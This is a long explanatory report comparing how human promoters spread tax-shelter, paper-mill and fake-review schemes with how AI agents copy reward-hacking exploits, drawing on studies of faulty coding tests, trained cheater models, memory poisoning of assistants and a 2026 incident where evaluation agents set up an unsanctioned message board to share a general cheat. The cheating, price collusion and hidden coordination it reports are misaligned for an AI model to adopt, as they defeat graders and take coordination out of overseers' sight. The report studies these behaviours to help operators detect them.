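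The prices in this example are much higher than real ones. A British parliamentary committee found fees of up to 20p per pound avoided. Li and colleagues point out that their main result doesn't depend on high prices, since clients who would avoid everything at a high price would also do so at a lower one. By their formula, the client in the example would keep avoiding the full £30,000 at 20p per pound until the authority's chance of winning passed 73%.

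That result depends heavily on there being no fine. A client who is defeated in court loses only the promoter's fee, so even a scheme that will probably fail can be worth buying. A marketplace would create the same incentive if it only deleted false completions. The model also assumes that clients know the legal risk, and it leaves out copying between clients, so it is a better guide to how promoters set prices than to how quickly an exploit spreads.

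### How KPMG and its partners sold BLIPS

KPMG sold a tax shelter called BLIPS to 186 people in about a year. The shelter gave each buyer a large paper loss to subtract from real income, although little of the money involved was ever at risk. The account below comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and interviewed people from the firms involved.

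**Design.** In the late 1990s KPMG decided to develop tax products that it could sell to many clients, partly because other accounting firms were succeeding with them. It opened a centre to generate ideas, which in 2001 had a target of 150 new ideas. The tax shelter BLIPS replaced OPIS, which had replaced FLIP. KPMG developed BLIPS with the law firm Sidley Austin Brown & Wood and with Presidio, an investment adviser headed by two former KPMG tax partners.

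**Approval.** KPMG's own experts had to agree that a product would more likely than not survive an IRS challenge. For BLIPS, that depended on whether buyers had a reasonable chance of making a profit apart from the tax saving. In May 1999 the main technical reviewer objected that buyers had only a remote chance of making a profit. His superiors pressed for a quick launch, and one asked whether the firm was "being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation". The reviewer gave way after the firm agreed to add more statements of fact to its opinion letter, though he wrote that he didn't like the product.

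**Finance.** Banks including Deutsche Bank and HVB lent each buyer the money that the shelter required, typically tens of millions of dollars. The loan terms kept almost all of this money under the bank's control. Deutsche Bank made more than $30 million from BLIPS.

KPMG and Presidio approached people with large gains to shelter. KPMG and the law firm each supplied an opinion letter. The letters were supposed to be independent, but the two firms had exchanged drafts, and many of the paragraphs were almost identical. KPMG also wrote the statements that clients supposedly made about their own reasons for investing. The law firm received $50,000 for each letter, often without speaking to the client.

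Nearly every buyer paid 7% of the loss they wanted to claim. An email from Presidio to KPMG broke down the price of a typical deal. The last column of the table applies the email's percentages to a $20 million loss.

| Part of the price | Share of the loss | For a $20 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees | 2.75% | $550,000 |
| Bank fees | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| KPMG's fee | 1.25% | $250,000 |
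| Net return to "Class A" | 0.91% | $182,000 |
| Trading loss | 0.70% | $140,000 |
| Guaranteed payment and net interest | 0.14% | $28,000 |
| Total | 7.00% | $1,400,000 |

KPMG estimated the tax saving at 20% to 45% of the loss, or $4 million to $9 million in this example. The buyer therefore paid about 16 to 35 cents for each dollar of tax saved.

The 186 buyers claimed losses of $4.4 billion. For the 169 whose tax effects were on record, federal revenue fell by $1.4 billion, or about $8 million per buyer. KPMG declared fees of $53 million from BLIPS, although other evidence suggested about $80 million. KPMG stopped selling the shelter after the IRS listed it as potentially abusive in September 2000.

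KPMG denied being a promoter and insisted its products were legitimate tax planning, but in 2005 it admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. According to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), BLIPS, FLIP, OPIS and a fourth shelter, SOS, had generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax. KPMG had sold its clients fraud as legal avoidance, so an operator can't rely on a promoter's description of an exploit, or even on a lawyer's letter supporting it.

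Promoters also copied each other. Wachovia Bank referred clients to KPMG for FLIP before selling it directly, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers also sold it. Shutting down one promoter may therefore leave the same exploit on sale elsewhere. Still, there were far fewer promoters than buyers. By October 2003 the IRS had identified about 6,400 buyers of abusive shelters and similar products, and almost 300 firms that appeared to have promoted them, or roughly one promoter for every 21 buyers.

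The Senate staff concluded that many clients would probably have paid the tax if KPMG hadn't urged them to avoid it. Their evidence is mainly about KPMG's sales methods, which suggest that buyers needed persuading. But the staff had no comparison group of similar people no promoter had approached, and someone with a $20 million gain could have bought a shelter from another firm. The investigators also chose most of their cases from KPMG's highest-earning products, so BLIPS probably sold far better than the typical product of the more than 500 the firm offered.

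### Paper mills and review brokers

Paper mills sell researchers authorship of scientific articles, many of them fabricated, and often arrange publication as well. The metric is a researcher's publication record, which universities and hospitals use in hiring and promotion. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson et al., 2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific articles was doubling every 15 years.

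Retractions were doubling only every 3.3 years, so journals were falling further behind. Some of the growth in suspected articles may reflect volunteers looking harder for them rather than growth in the trade. Richardson and colleagues also found that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* had handled 1.3% of all its articles but about 30% of those it later retracted. They also followed a broker that replaced journals on its list after a major index had dropped them. A paper mill can thus reuse its contacts with journals, as KPMG could reuse its contacts with banks.

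He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers sought fake reviews in private Facebook groups. A recruited reviewer would buy the product, give it a high rating and receive a refund. Ratings and sales rose at first. After the seller stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but took more than 100 days on average to do so.

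A review broker's costs differ from a tax promoter's. Every fake review requires another recruit and usually another refund, so the cost per review never gets close to zero. The broker saves money by using the same recruits for many sellers, but this makes the trade easier to trace, because unrelated products end up with an unusual number of reviewers in common. A companion study of Amazon used these shared reviewers to identify products that had bought reviews.

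### Selling recommendations from AI assistants

As more people ask AI assistants what to buy, companies have begun paying to appear in the answers. Marketing agencies call this service generative engine optimisation. Some of it only makes accurate information easier for an assistant to find. But *GEO* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) found that rewriting a web page could make it up to 40% more visible in generated answers, without any change to the product or organisation behind it.

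Microsoft's security researchers described a clearer exploit in February 2026. They found that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to plant instructions in assistants' memories so that the assistants would favour those companies in later conversations. Ready-made tools let companies try this with little technical skill. A company using one may consider this ordinary marketing, just as some KPMG clients may have thought they were buying ordinary tax advice.

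This evidence shows that companies are using the exploit and that others supply the means to do so. It doesn't show how often the planted instructions worked, or how much of the uptake came from paid promoters. An investigator would need the suppliers' sales records to compare this trade with tax shelters or paper mills.

### When advisers spread avoidance and when they prevent it

Advisers can also stop their clients from breaking rules, so a shared adviser isn't necessarily a promoter. *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance* (Klepper, Mazur and Nagin, 1991) found that tax preparers discouraged violations of clear laws but helped clients take advantage of ambiguous ones. Preparers risk a penalty for helping with an obvious violation, and their expertise is more valuable when a rule is ambiguous. This suggests that the same adviser could slow the spread of one exploit and speed up the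 spread of another.

Auditors have similarly mixed incentives. They see the methods many companies use to reduce their taxes, and suggesting a useful one to a client may help them keep that client. But they have a duty of confidentiality, and could damage their reputation or face a lawsuit if the suggestion fails. *Tax knowledge diffusion through individual auditor network ties* (Lim, Shevlin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the incentive to share or the incentive not to was stronger in China, where audit reports name the partners responsible.

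Companies paid lower tax rates if their audit partner also worked for low-tax companies. The association was stronger when the partner had served the low-tax company for longer, and when the partner had attended the same school as the other client's executives. But some partners may just be good at reducing taxes, which could produce the association without any ideas passing from one client to another. Lim and colleagues therefore looked at companies whose existing partner had just started auditing a low-tax company. These companies' tax rates fell compared with the year before, as expected if the partner was bringing back new ideas.

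The association was weaker among clients of the ten largest audit firms, which have more reputation to lose. It doesn't show that partners sold anything, since they may have passed on a lawful idea in conversation, as a director who sits on two boards might. But clients with ties to low-tax companies paid higher audit fees if their executives had no social connection to the partner, so some partners may have charged for what they knew.

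Cen and colleagues found that low-tax customers had more influence on their suppliers' taxes when the customer and supplier used the same auditor. The result also held in tests that used changes of auditor. They cite other research suggesting that tax planning can spread between companies that use the same bank.

These findings can be true even though Brown found that users of the life-insurance shelter weren't concentrated among particular audit firms. According to court documents that Lim and colleagues cite, the energy company AEP first considered that shelter at its auditor's suggestion. If every large audit firm suggested it to some clients, its users would be spread across all the firms. A test for concentration can therefore miss an exploit that the whole profession is selling, though it can reveal one dominant promoter.

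The company's own auditor may also be the wrong firm to check. According to GAO (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the rules had allowed accounting firms to sell tax-shelter services to companies they audited. Accounting Today reported the agency's finding that 207 Fortune 500 companies bought shelters from accounting firms between 1998 and 2003. Only 61 Fortune 500 companies had deals involving their own auditor, so an investigator who checked only each buyer's auditor would have missed most of the sales.

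### Signs of a promoter

Four patterns suggest that a promoter is supplying an exploit. Each also has other possible explanations, so an operator should look for several together.

| Sign | How it appeared in the KPMG case | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with no other link | KPMG found potential buyers in its own tax records and by cold-calling | Independent discovery, or ties that the operator doesn't know about |
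| Identical documents | Buyers received nearly identical opinion letters | Direct copying, or the same software template |
| Adoption in batches | All 186 BLIPS sales took place in about a year | A deadline, a news report or a rule change |
| A common fee or address | Nearly all BLIPS buyers paid 7% of their loss, usually to Presidio | A bank or registration agent that serves thousands of ordinary customers |

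Suppose 30 marketplace sellers start recording false completions within two weeks of each other. They have different developers, run on different models and share no forum, but all of them recently paid the same account. The operator should check everyone else who paid that account. If the account belongs to a promoter, these other customers will probably use the exploit far more often than similar sellers who didn't pay, whereas customers of an ordinary payment processor will probably use it about as often as anyone else.

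A promoter can easily hide some of these signs, for example by rewording documents or spacing out the start dates. Payments are harder to hide, because the promoter has to collect them from every client and share them with anyone who helped. BLIPS buyers typically paid Presidio, which divided the money among KPMG, the bank and the law firm. An investigator who followed a single client's payment could have found the businesses that designed, financed and approved the shelter.

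## Measuring how AI agents copy exploits from one another

Many AI agents work from each other's code and notes, so they can pick up an exploit without paying a promoter. They are easier to study than taxpayers or companies because a researcher can randomly choose which agents see an exploit.

### A task that only a cheat can pass

The basic experiment uses a programming task with a set of automated tests, one of which is wrong. For example, the task might be to add two numbers, with one test that checks that 2 + 2 equals 5. Only a program written to satisfy the mistake passes that test. The instructions forbid such programs, so the researcher can count every pass on that test as a cheat. The researcher then varies what agents see of each other's work and compares the number of cheats.

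Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made tasks like this by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks. They found that cheating depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. On one set of tasks, the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% under a stricter prompt that told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A fair test of copying therefore has to give every agent the same instructions.

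Counting passes also avoids relying on what agents admit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked about it, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

In November 2026 Vaid reported 17 experiments based on these tasks, each with a design and analysis fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had its own copy of the task and could run the visible tests before submitting. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. Software flagged suspected cheats, and language models checked them without being told what each agent had seen.

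Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, each entry was labeled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the most detailed results may not apply to other models.

### Why a third of agents cheated with nobody to copy

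When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round. The shared record was still empty, so they had no cheat to copy and must have discovered the exploit independently.

Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that any code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. Being on a large team wasn't enough to cause cheating either. In another experiment with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256, and none of 155 did in teams of seven.

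The sentence may have led agents to treat passing the tests as the real goal, even though it gave no hint of how to cheat and the instructions still prohibited cheating. An operator could make the same mistake by telling marketplace sellers that any job recorded as finished counts towards their score. That might raise the rate at which sellers discover exploits before any seller has one to copy.

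### The effect of one accepted cheat

In the teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But teammates were working on the same problem, and if it was especially tempting to cheat on, several of them might have done so without influencing each other.

Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record and choosing which agents saw one. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record.

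| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the acceptance sentence by itself also produced a rate of 44%. A good part of the gap between 7% when it worked alone and 94% in teams therefore seems to come from the instructions rather than from copying. GPT-4.1 seldom cheated without an example, so the example accounted for most of the difference in that model.

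The first cheat had by far the largest effect, and two more added only 4 to 10 percentage points. A copying rate that rises in proportion to the share of agents using the exploit therefore doesn't suit a team whose members all read the same record. If that record contains three accepted cheats, deleting one would probably achieve little.

Agents copied the idea of a cheat more than its text. In the experiment with single agents, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for matching passages would have found no sign of copying. Agents were also more likely to copy a real cheat by another agent (48 of 84) than an example written by the experimenters (11 of 84). Tests that use artificial examples may therefore underestimate copying.

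Vaid found copying in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Carrying the cheat to a new problem

An agent that has copied one cheat may go on to cheat on another problem. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty both times.

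The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In that case, 39% of the fresh agents cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't, a gap small enough to be chance. The models' weights, the numbers set during training, stayed fixed throughout, so the carry-over must have come from the text of the conversation, which still contained the earlier problem and the agent's response. The notes may have left out the exploit, so a more detailed handover could pass on more of the cheating.

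### One cheater among 256 agents

To see whether a cheat could spread beyond a small team, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the unlabelled code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 other planted agents submitted correct code. In some networks the honest agents posted warnings, which reduced cheating. In networks where they stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose every round, from 11% just after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

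The planted cheater can't have directly caused most of the first wave. Each network had 191 other agents, so a first wave of 11% is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so about 15 or more agents must have cheated without seeing its code.

They may have been reacting to failure. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of the agents with an empty record. Seeing others fail gives an agent reason to think honest work won't pass and to look for another way. Honest agents can therefore lead others to discover an exploit independently, even if they don't know one exists.

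Later cheating followed the links between agents. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Homophily can't explain this gap, because all the agents ran on the same model and Vaid assigned their neighbours. The cheat reached more agents when links were random (34%) than when an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to each other (26%). Random links expose more new agents to a cheat, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

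On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Judging by the number of agents, Vaid seems to have given this problem to four separate networks, not to agents that had already worked on the first. The result therefore doesn't contradict the carry-over finding, but it shows that a persistent cheater can fail to start any spread. If the 2% includes agents from these networks, part of the gap in the comparison between neighbours reflects the difference between the two problems.

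### Transfer from agents trained to cheat

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cheat and then let other agents see their work. They first trained small open models on invented documents about coding tests, including descriptions of ways to fool the tests. After some ordinary instruction training, they rewarded the models for passing tests with known weaknesses, which the models learned to exploit. Models that had only the documents or only the rewards passed on almost no cheating to other agents.

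Hu and colleagues used two of the trained models as sources. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mainly made failed tests appear as passes. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mainly ended the test run before it could record a failure. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known technique, passed the weak check and failed a stricter one. They inspected 400 of these submissions by hand and confirmed that all were cheats.

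The targets were agents based on 14 models, none of which had received this training. Each target saw three, five or ten of a source's solutions to other tasks, with a note that all had passed the automated grader. The instructions didn't forbid cheating. After seeing ten solutions from the Qwen-based source, GPT-5.5 cheated in under 1% of its submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 85%.

The form of the exploit made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in only about 19% of submissions after seeing ten solutions from the Gemma-based source. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-based source's cheat looked like a reusable testing tool, which a programmer might reasonably adopt, while the Gemma-based source's cheat looked unrelated to the task.

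They also tested two less direct routes. In the first, a source and a target solved the same tasks over 12 rounds, and both could add to a shared memory that the target consulted. In the second, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the target turned it into code. The table gives cheating rates for seven of the targets, each paired with the Qwen-based source. For plans, the rate is the percentage of problems on which the target cheated at least once.

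| Target | Ten code examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt | Plan, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
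| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 40.9% |

Shared memory spread cheating less effectively than code examples for most of these targets, perhaps because it also held failed attempts and the target's own work, which diluted the cheats. Plans led to cheating even in models that had not copied cheats from code examples. Llama-3.3-70B never copied a cheat from the Qwen-based source's examples, but it cheated on 41% of problems when that source could revise its plan after each failure. With a plan from an untrained planner, no target cheated on more than about 1% of problems. An operator who tests a model's resistance through only one channel could therefore miss its weakness in another.

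A low cheating rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5 failed a task and received the test results, it cheated on a later attempt 15% to 25% of the time, depending on how many examples it had seen from the Qwen-based source. As in Vaid's networks, failure seems to make an exploit more attractive.

Hu and colleagues created the first cheaters, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Their results therefore show how readily agents copy an exploit, but give much less evidence of how often one first appears in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which exploits seem to have spread through a swarm of agents, though it isn't yet clear how strongly they spread.

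### Why chains grow on hard tasks and fade on easier ones

An exploit lasts longer if agents that copied it pass it on. To test whether they do, Hu and colleagues arranged targets in chains of six. The original source supplied examples only to the first target. Each later target saw passing solutions from the one before it, whether or not those solutions cheated.

On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally replaced the cheats. But on hard tasks, which a model solved honestly in at most half of its attempts, several chains kept cheating after the source was gone. The share of cheats grew in one of these chains, which consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents and started with the Gemma-based source's cheat.

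This happens because only passing solutions move down the chain. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and cheats successfully in 20 of them. If the tasks are easy, it might also produce 60 honest solutions that pass, so cheats make up 25% of the solutions the next agent can see. If the tasks are hard and only 10 honest solutions pass, cheats make up 67%, even though the agent cheated just as often. Hu and colleagues express this balance between cheats and honest passes as a propagation factor, which is above one when a small share of cheats grows along the chain.

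They checked the explanation by adding genuine solutions to the examples in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. Without additions, the share of cheats grew. When the added genuine solutions made up about 69% of the candidate solutions, all three chains stopped passing on cheats by the third agent.

The exploit also changed along these chains, and such changes can make a copied exploit more likely to spread than the original. Later agents hid it inside otherwise normal code and added comments justifying it, and these comments became more common and more persuasive. When Hu and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B ten solutions by the sixth agent, it cheated in 87% of its submissions, compared with 16% when they showed it the original source's solutions.

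### Why the models' ranking changes

The two studies disagree about which developer's models are most likely to copy. In Hu's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most susceptible model and GPT-5.5 was one of the least. Vaid found copying in every OpenAI model but none in Claude Opus 5.5. Differences between versions may explain some of the disagreement, since Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Claude Opus 4.7 in Hu's experiments.

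The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had a rule against cheating and a way to report a faulty test, but Hu's targets had neither. A model that follows explicit rules closely but readily adopts its team's methods might do well in the first setting and badly in the second. A model may also fail to copy an exploit because it can't recognise it or make it work, as Hu and colleagues point out.

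The same two models behaved almost alike in AISI's tests of hacking ability, which The Next Web reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each model had 475 runs. GPT-5.5 broke the limits of the task in 11.4% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. In Hu's experiments, their copying rates were more than 80 percentage points apart with ten examples from the Qwen-based source. The figures don't conflict, because AISI counted forbidden shortcuts rather than copying, but an operator can't safely choose a model by its rank in someone else's test.

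### Does a cheat supply a method or permission?

An agent that reads a cheat in a shared record sees a method that works. If the record also labels the cheat as accepted, the agent may conclude that the method is allowed. An operator would hide the code to keep agents from learning the method, and correct the label to keep them from thinking it is allowed.

The best evidence that permission leads agents to cheat is that the acceptance sentence made many of them cheat without showing them how. Agents that copied an accepted cheat also often cited its acceptance in their written reasoning, although this reasoning can omit the real cause. Vaid looked for more direct evidence in Llama-3.1-8B with a probe trained to detect, from the model's internal activity, when it had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored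 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak support.

Other results are easier to explain if agents also learn a method of cheating. Cheats spread through the 256-agent networks without labels. In a team experiment with neither labels nor the acceptance sentence, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Most agents also copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected. Still, an unlabelled cheat may suggest that the team tolerates cheating. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, with no teammate involved, the number cheating rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60. Saying that the code came from an accepted teammate made no difference in that test, which is hard to explain if agents copy cheats only because they seem permitted.

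Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, but Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for a company. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. An assistant can break this rule by picking a cheaper supplier, so it has no method to learn from hearing about another agent.

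News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two of the 12 models. Some of the others already complied so rarely that their compliance had little room to fall. Such news is also weaker encouragement than approval, since it suggests that breaking the rule is safe rather than allowed. Permission from a manager had a much stronger effect. When the assistant's instructions included a manager's general authorisation to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty.

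Whether agents need to see an exploit or only a hint that cheating is acceptable probably depends on how hard the exploit is to invent. GPT-5.6 Luna could work out how to satisfy a faulty test without help, so the hint was enough to get many agents to cheat. The exploits in Hu and colleagues' experiments were less obvious. When the researchers gave two Gemini models only genuine solutions as examples, neither model used any of the known cheats, though the instructions didn't forbid them, so these models apparently needed to see the method first.

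## Tracing exploits through shared code, prompts, memory and models

Agents that never see each other's cheats can still get the same exploit from something they all use, such as a code library or an underlying model. An operator who mistakes this for copying may spend weeks investigating ties between sellers who have never been in contact.

### Telling a common source from copying

A common source passes an exploit directly to many users, rather than the exploit spreading from one user to the next. Food poisoning and flu differ in the same way. Fifty wedding guests fall ill on the same night because they ate the same dish, while flu spreads from guest to guest over the following weeks.

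Suppose 400 of the marketplace's 1,000 sellers rely on the same job-tracking library, and an update makes it record unfinished jobs as complete. If nearly all of them install the update within three days, the number of sellers with false completions will jump to almost 400 and then level off, because the other 600 don't use the library. If sellers were instead copying the trick from each other, the number would start small and grow gradually, and the trick would spread beyond the library's users.

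The operator can test for this by separating the sellers who installed the update from those who didn't and looking at ties within each group. If the library explains everything, a seller with five cheating contacts will be no more likely to cheat than one in the same group with none. If contacts still make a difference, sellers are probably copying as well, or they share something else that the operator hasn't found.

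The two can also combine, depending on who can change the source. Usually only a library's maintainers can change it, so exploits pass only from them to the users. But anyone can post on an open message board, so one agent's discovery can reach every agent that reads it. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a similar distinction between misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent and misbehaviour that a feature of a shared environment triggers in many agents.

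| Shared source | Who can change it | How long an exploit lasts there | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code library or add-on | Its maintainers | Until each user installs a corrected version | Version numbers and installation dates |
| Prompt template | Its author, and anyone who edits a copy | As long as anyone uses a copy | The same wording in many agents' instructions |
| Shared memory | Any agent with permission to write | Until someone deletes the entry | Dated entries, and sometimes a log of readers |
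| Message channel | Any agent that can post | Until someone clears it | Messages and replies |
| Training data | The model's developer | As long as anyone uses a model trained on it | Similar cheats by models with the same training |
| Base model | The model's developer | Until users change models | The same cheat by copies with no contact |

### Code libraries, add-ons and prompt templates

An exploit in a shared library can spread quickly because many programs install updates automatically. Removing it can take much longer, since some users keep their software at a particular version and would still have the exploit long after the maintainers removed it. The operator can look for the source by comparing sellers on different versions. If sellers on version 4 record false completions and similar sellers on version 3 don't, the update is the likely cause. Sellers who update promptly may differ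 from those who don't, so it helps to check whether each seller's false completions began on the day it updated.

There is little public evidence of exploits spreading among agents through prompt templates or add-ons, which are packages of tools or instructions that users attach to an agent. The closest documented cases are the health-records program that gave clinics undeserved certification and the ready-made tools that companies used to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories. The shortage of evidence doesn't show that such cases are rare, because users have little reason to investigate an add-on whose exploit raises their scores.

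The evidence is better for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare agents. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. Every agent that attempts a flawed task encounters the same flaw, so several agents can cheat in the same way without copying one another. However, the audit doesn't show how many agents would exploit these flaws in an ordinary test.

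Prompt templates are harder to trace than libraries because people copy and edit them. Correcting the original doesn't correct the copies, which usually have no version number. An operator could search agents' instructions for shared wording, but the wording responsible may not mention an exploit. In Vaid's experiments, the responsible sentence accurately described how the system accepted work.

A template can also teach an exploit by forbidding it. Hu and colleagues wrote instructions that described three ways to cheat on a programming test, in five versions that ranged from requesting the cheats to prohibiting them. They trained four small open models with rewards for passing the test. All four learned to cheat, and their rate of genuine solutions stayed near zero. The prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. These models had 500 steps of training that rewarded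 cheating, so the same prompt might have much less effect on a model that is no longer being trained. Even so, a marketplace that sends every seller a detailed list of banned tricks could be teaching sellers how to use them.

### Shared memory and message channels

Some agents save notes that they or other agents consult on later tasks. An exploit in these notes can remain after the agent that found it is gone, or that agent may reuse it later. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as an agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when the same cheat appeared to be a teammate's. For most of the models Hu and colleagues tested, cheating spread less effectively through shared memory than through code examples. Vaid considers it an open question whether a cheat stored in shared memory has lasting effects.

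A memory system can record which agent read each entry and when. Operators usually lack this exposure data when they study people. An agent that cheated before it first opened the entry describing an exploit can't have learned the exploit there. If an agent cheated soon after opening the entry, it might have learned the exploit from it, and the operator can compare it with agents that had the same task but didn't open the entry.

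Agents can communicate through channels that weren't designed for it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold identical goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny without any direct channel, by watching the public listings. If a marketplace operator switched off chat between sellers, they could therefore still communicate as long as they could see each other's listings.

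Yet a channel spreads little if few agents post to it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) studied 140 teams in which three agents worked with a fourth that broke the rules. Of the 420 other agents, 332 read the rule-breaker's message, but agents in only nine teams posted anything. In teams without monitoring, 70% of agents cheated with the rule-breaker present, compared with 64% when the fourth agent was silent. The experiment found no clear evidence that the other three passed cheating among themselves, but with only 11 posts to study, it had little chance of finding any.

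### The message board of July 2026

The largest documented case of a shared channel comes from a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but some began leaving messages on a server that all the agents could reach. The public learned of the evaluation because of a later breach at another company, Hugging Face. Two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied this message board.

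On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that 53 agents had posted within three hours and 76 within six. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, reports that within four hours the agents had a general cheat that let them produce the correct answer to any task in the evaluation without solving it. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

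The total partly reflects how many agents OpenAI launched, and not just spread from agent to agent. Many of the 1,200 came from new batches that started on 10 and 11 July. If a fixed share of new agents finds a message board, doubling the number of new agents will double the number who join, even if the board has become no more contagious. Early growth also slowed. The board gained 53 posters in its first three hours and 23 in the next three, possibly because it was starting to run out of agents likely to find it.

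To measure contagion, an investigator would divide the number of agents that joined each hour by the number that were running and hadn't yet joined. The investigators' graph of new joiners can't provide that rate because it includes only agents that eventually used the board and leaves out the large majority, which never did.

The agents that found the board were also unusual. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that discovered the board usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, which led them to the server, where they noticed the messages. The board therefore didn't prompt most of them to look for a cheat, although it could have made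 them more persistent and given them better methods.

However, agents did influence each other. A newcomer could join only after finding messages that others had left, and many agents' written reasoning describes finding them. The board's founder saw the replies and concluded that many agents had "simultaneously discovered messaging", apparently without realising that its own post had prompted the replies. An operator who looked only at the dates might make the same mistake.

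It is less clear how the general cheat spread. An agent proposed it on the main board within an hour of that board's first message, and another later confirmed that it worked. But a message had already announced the same idea on a separate board, which other agents had started about five hours before the main one. Both announcements said, in almost the same words, that a public paper confirmed it. One agent may have copied the other, or both may have read the paper. The similar wording doesn't show which happened, because about 95% of the agents ran on the same model and could have phrased the idea alike without copying. The main board's founder didn't know about the earlier board, so agents set up a channel independently at least twice.

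The 1,200 agents on the board were all exposed to the exploit, but the share that used it to raise their scores could have been much smaller. Most already had a correct answer through cheating and kept looking for a way around a further check, because they believed the grader would also examine how they had obtained the answer. The grader only checked the answer itself.

### A channel that came back

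Agents may start a new channel after one is cleared. OpenAI traces the first message board to 12 May, during training runs for several new models. In early July its security team rebuilt the server after an outage, which erased that board as a side effect. Agents had a new one running by 8 July.

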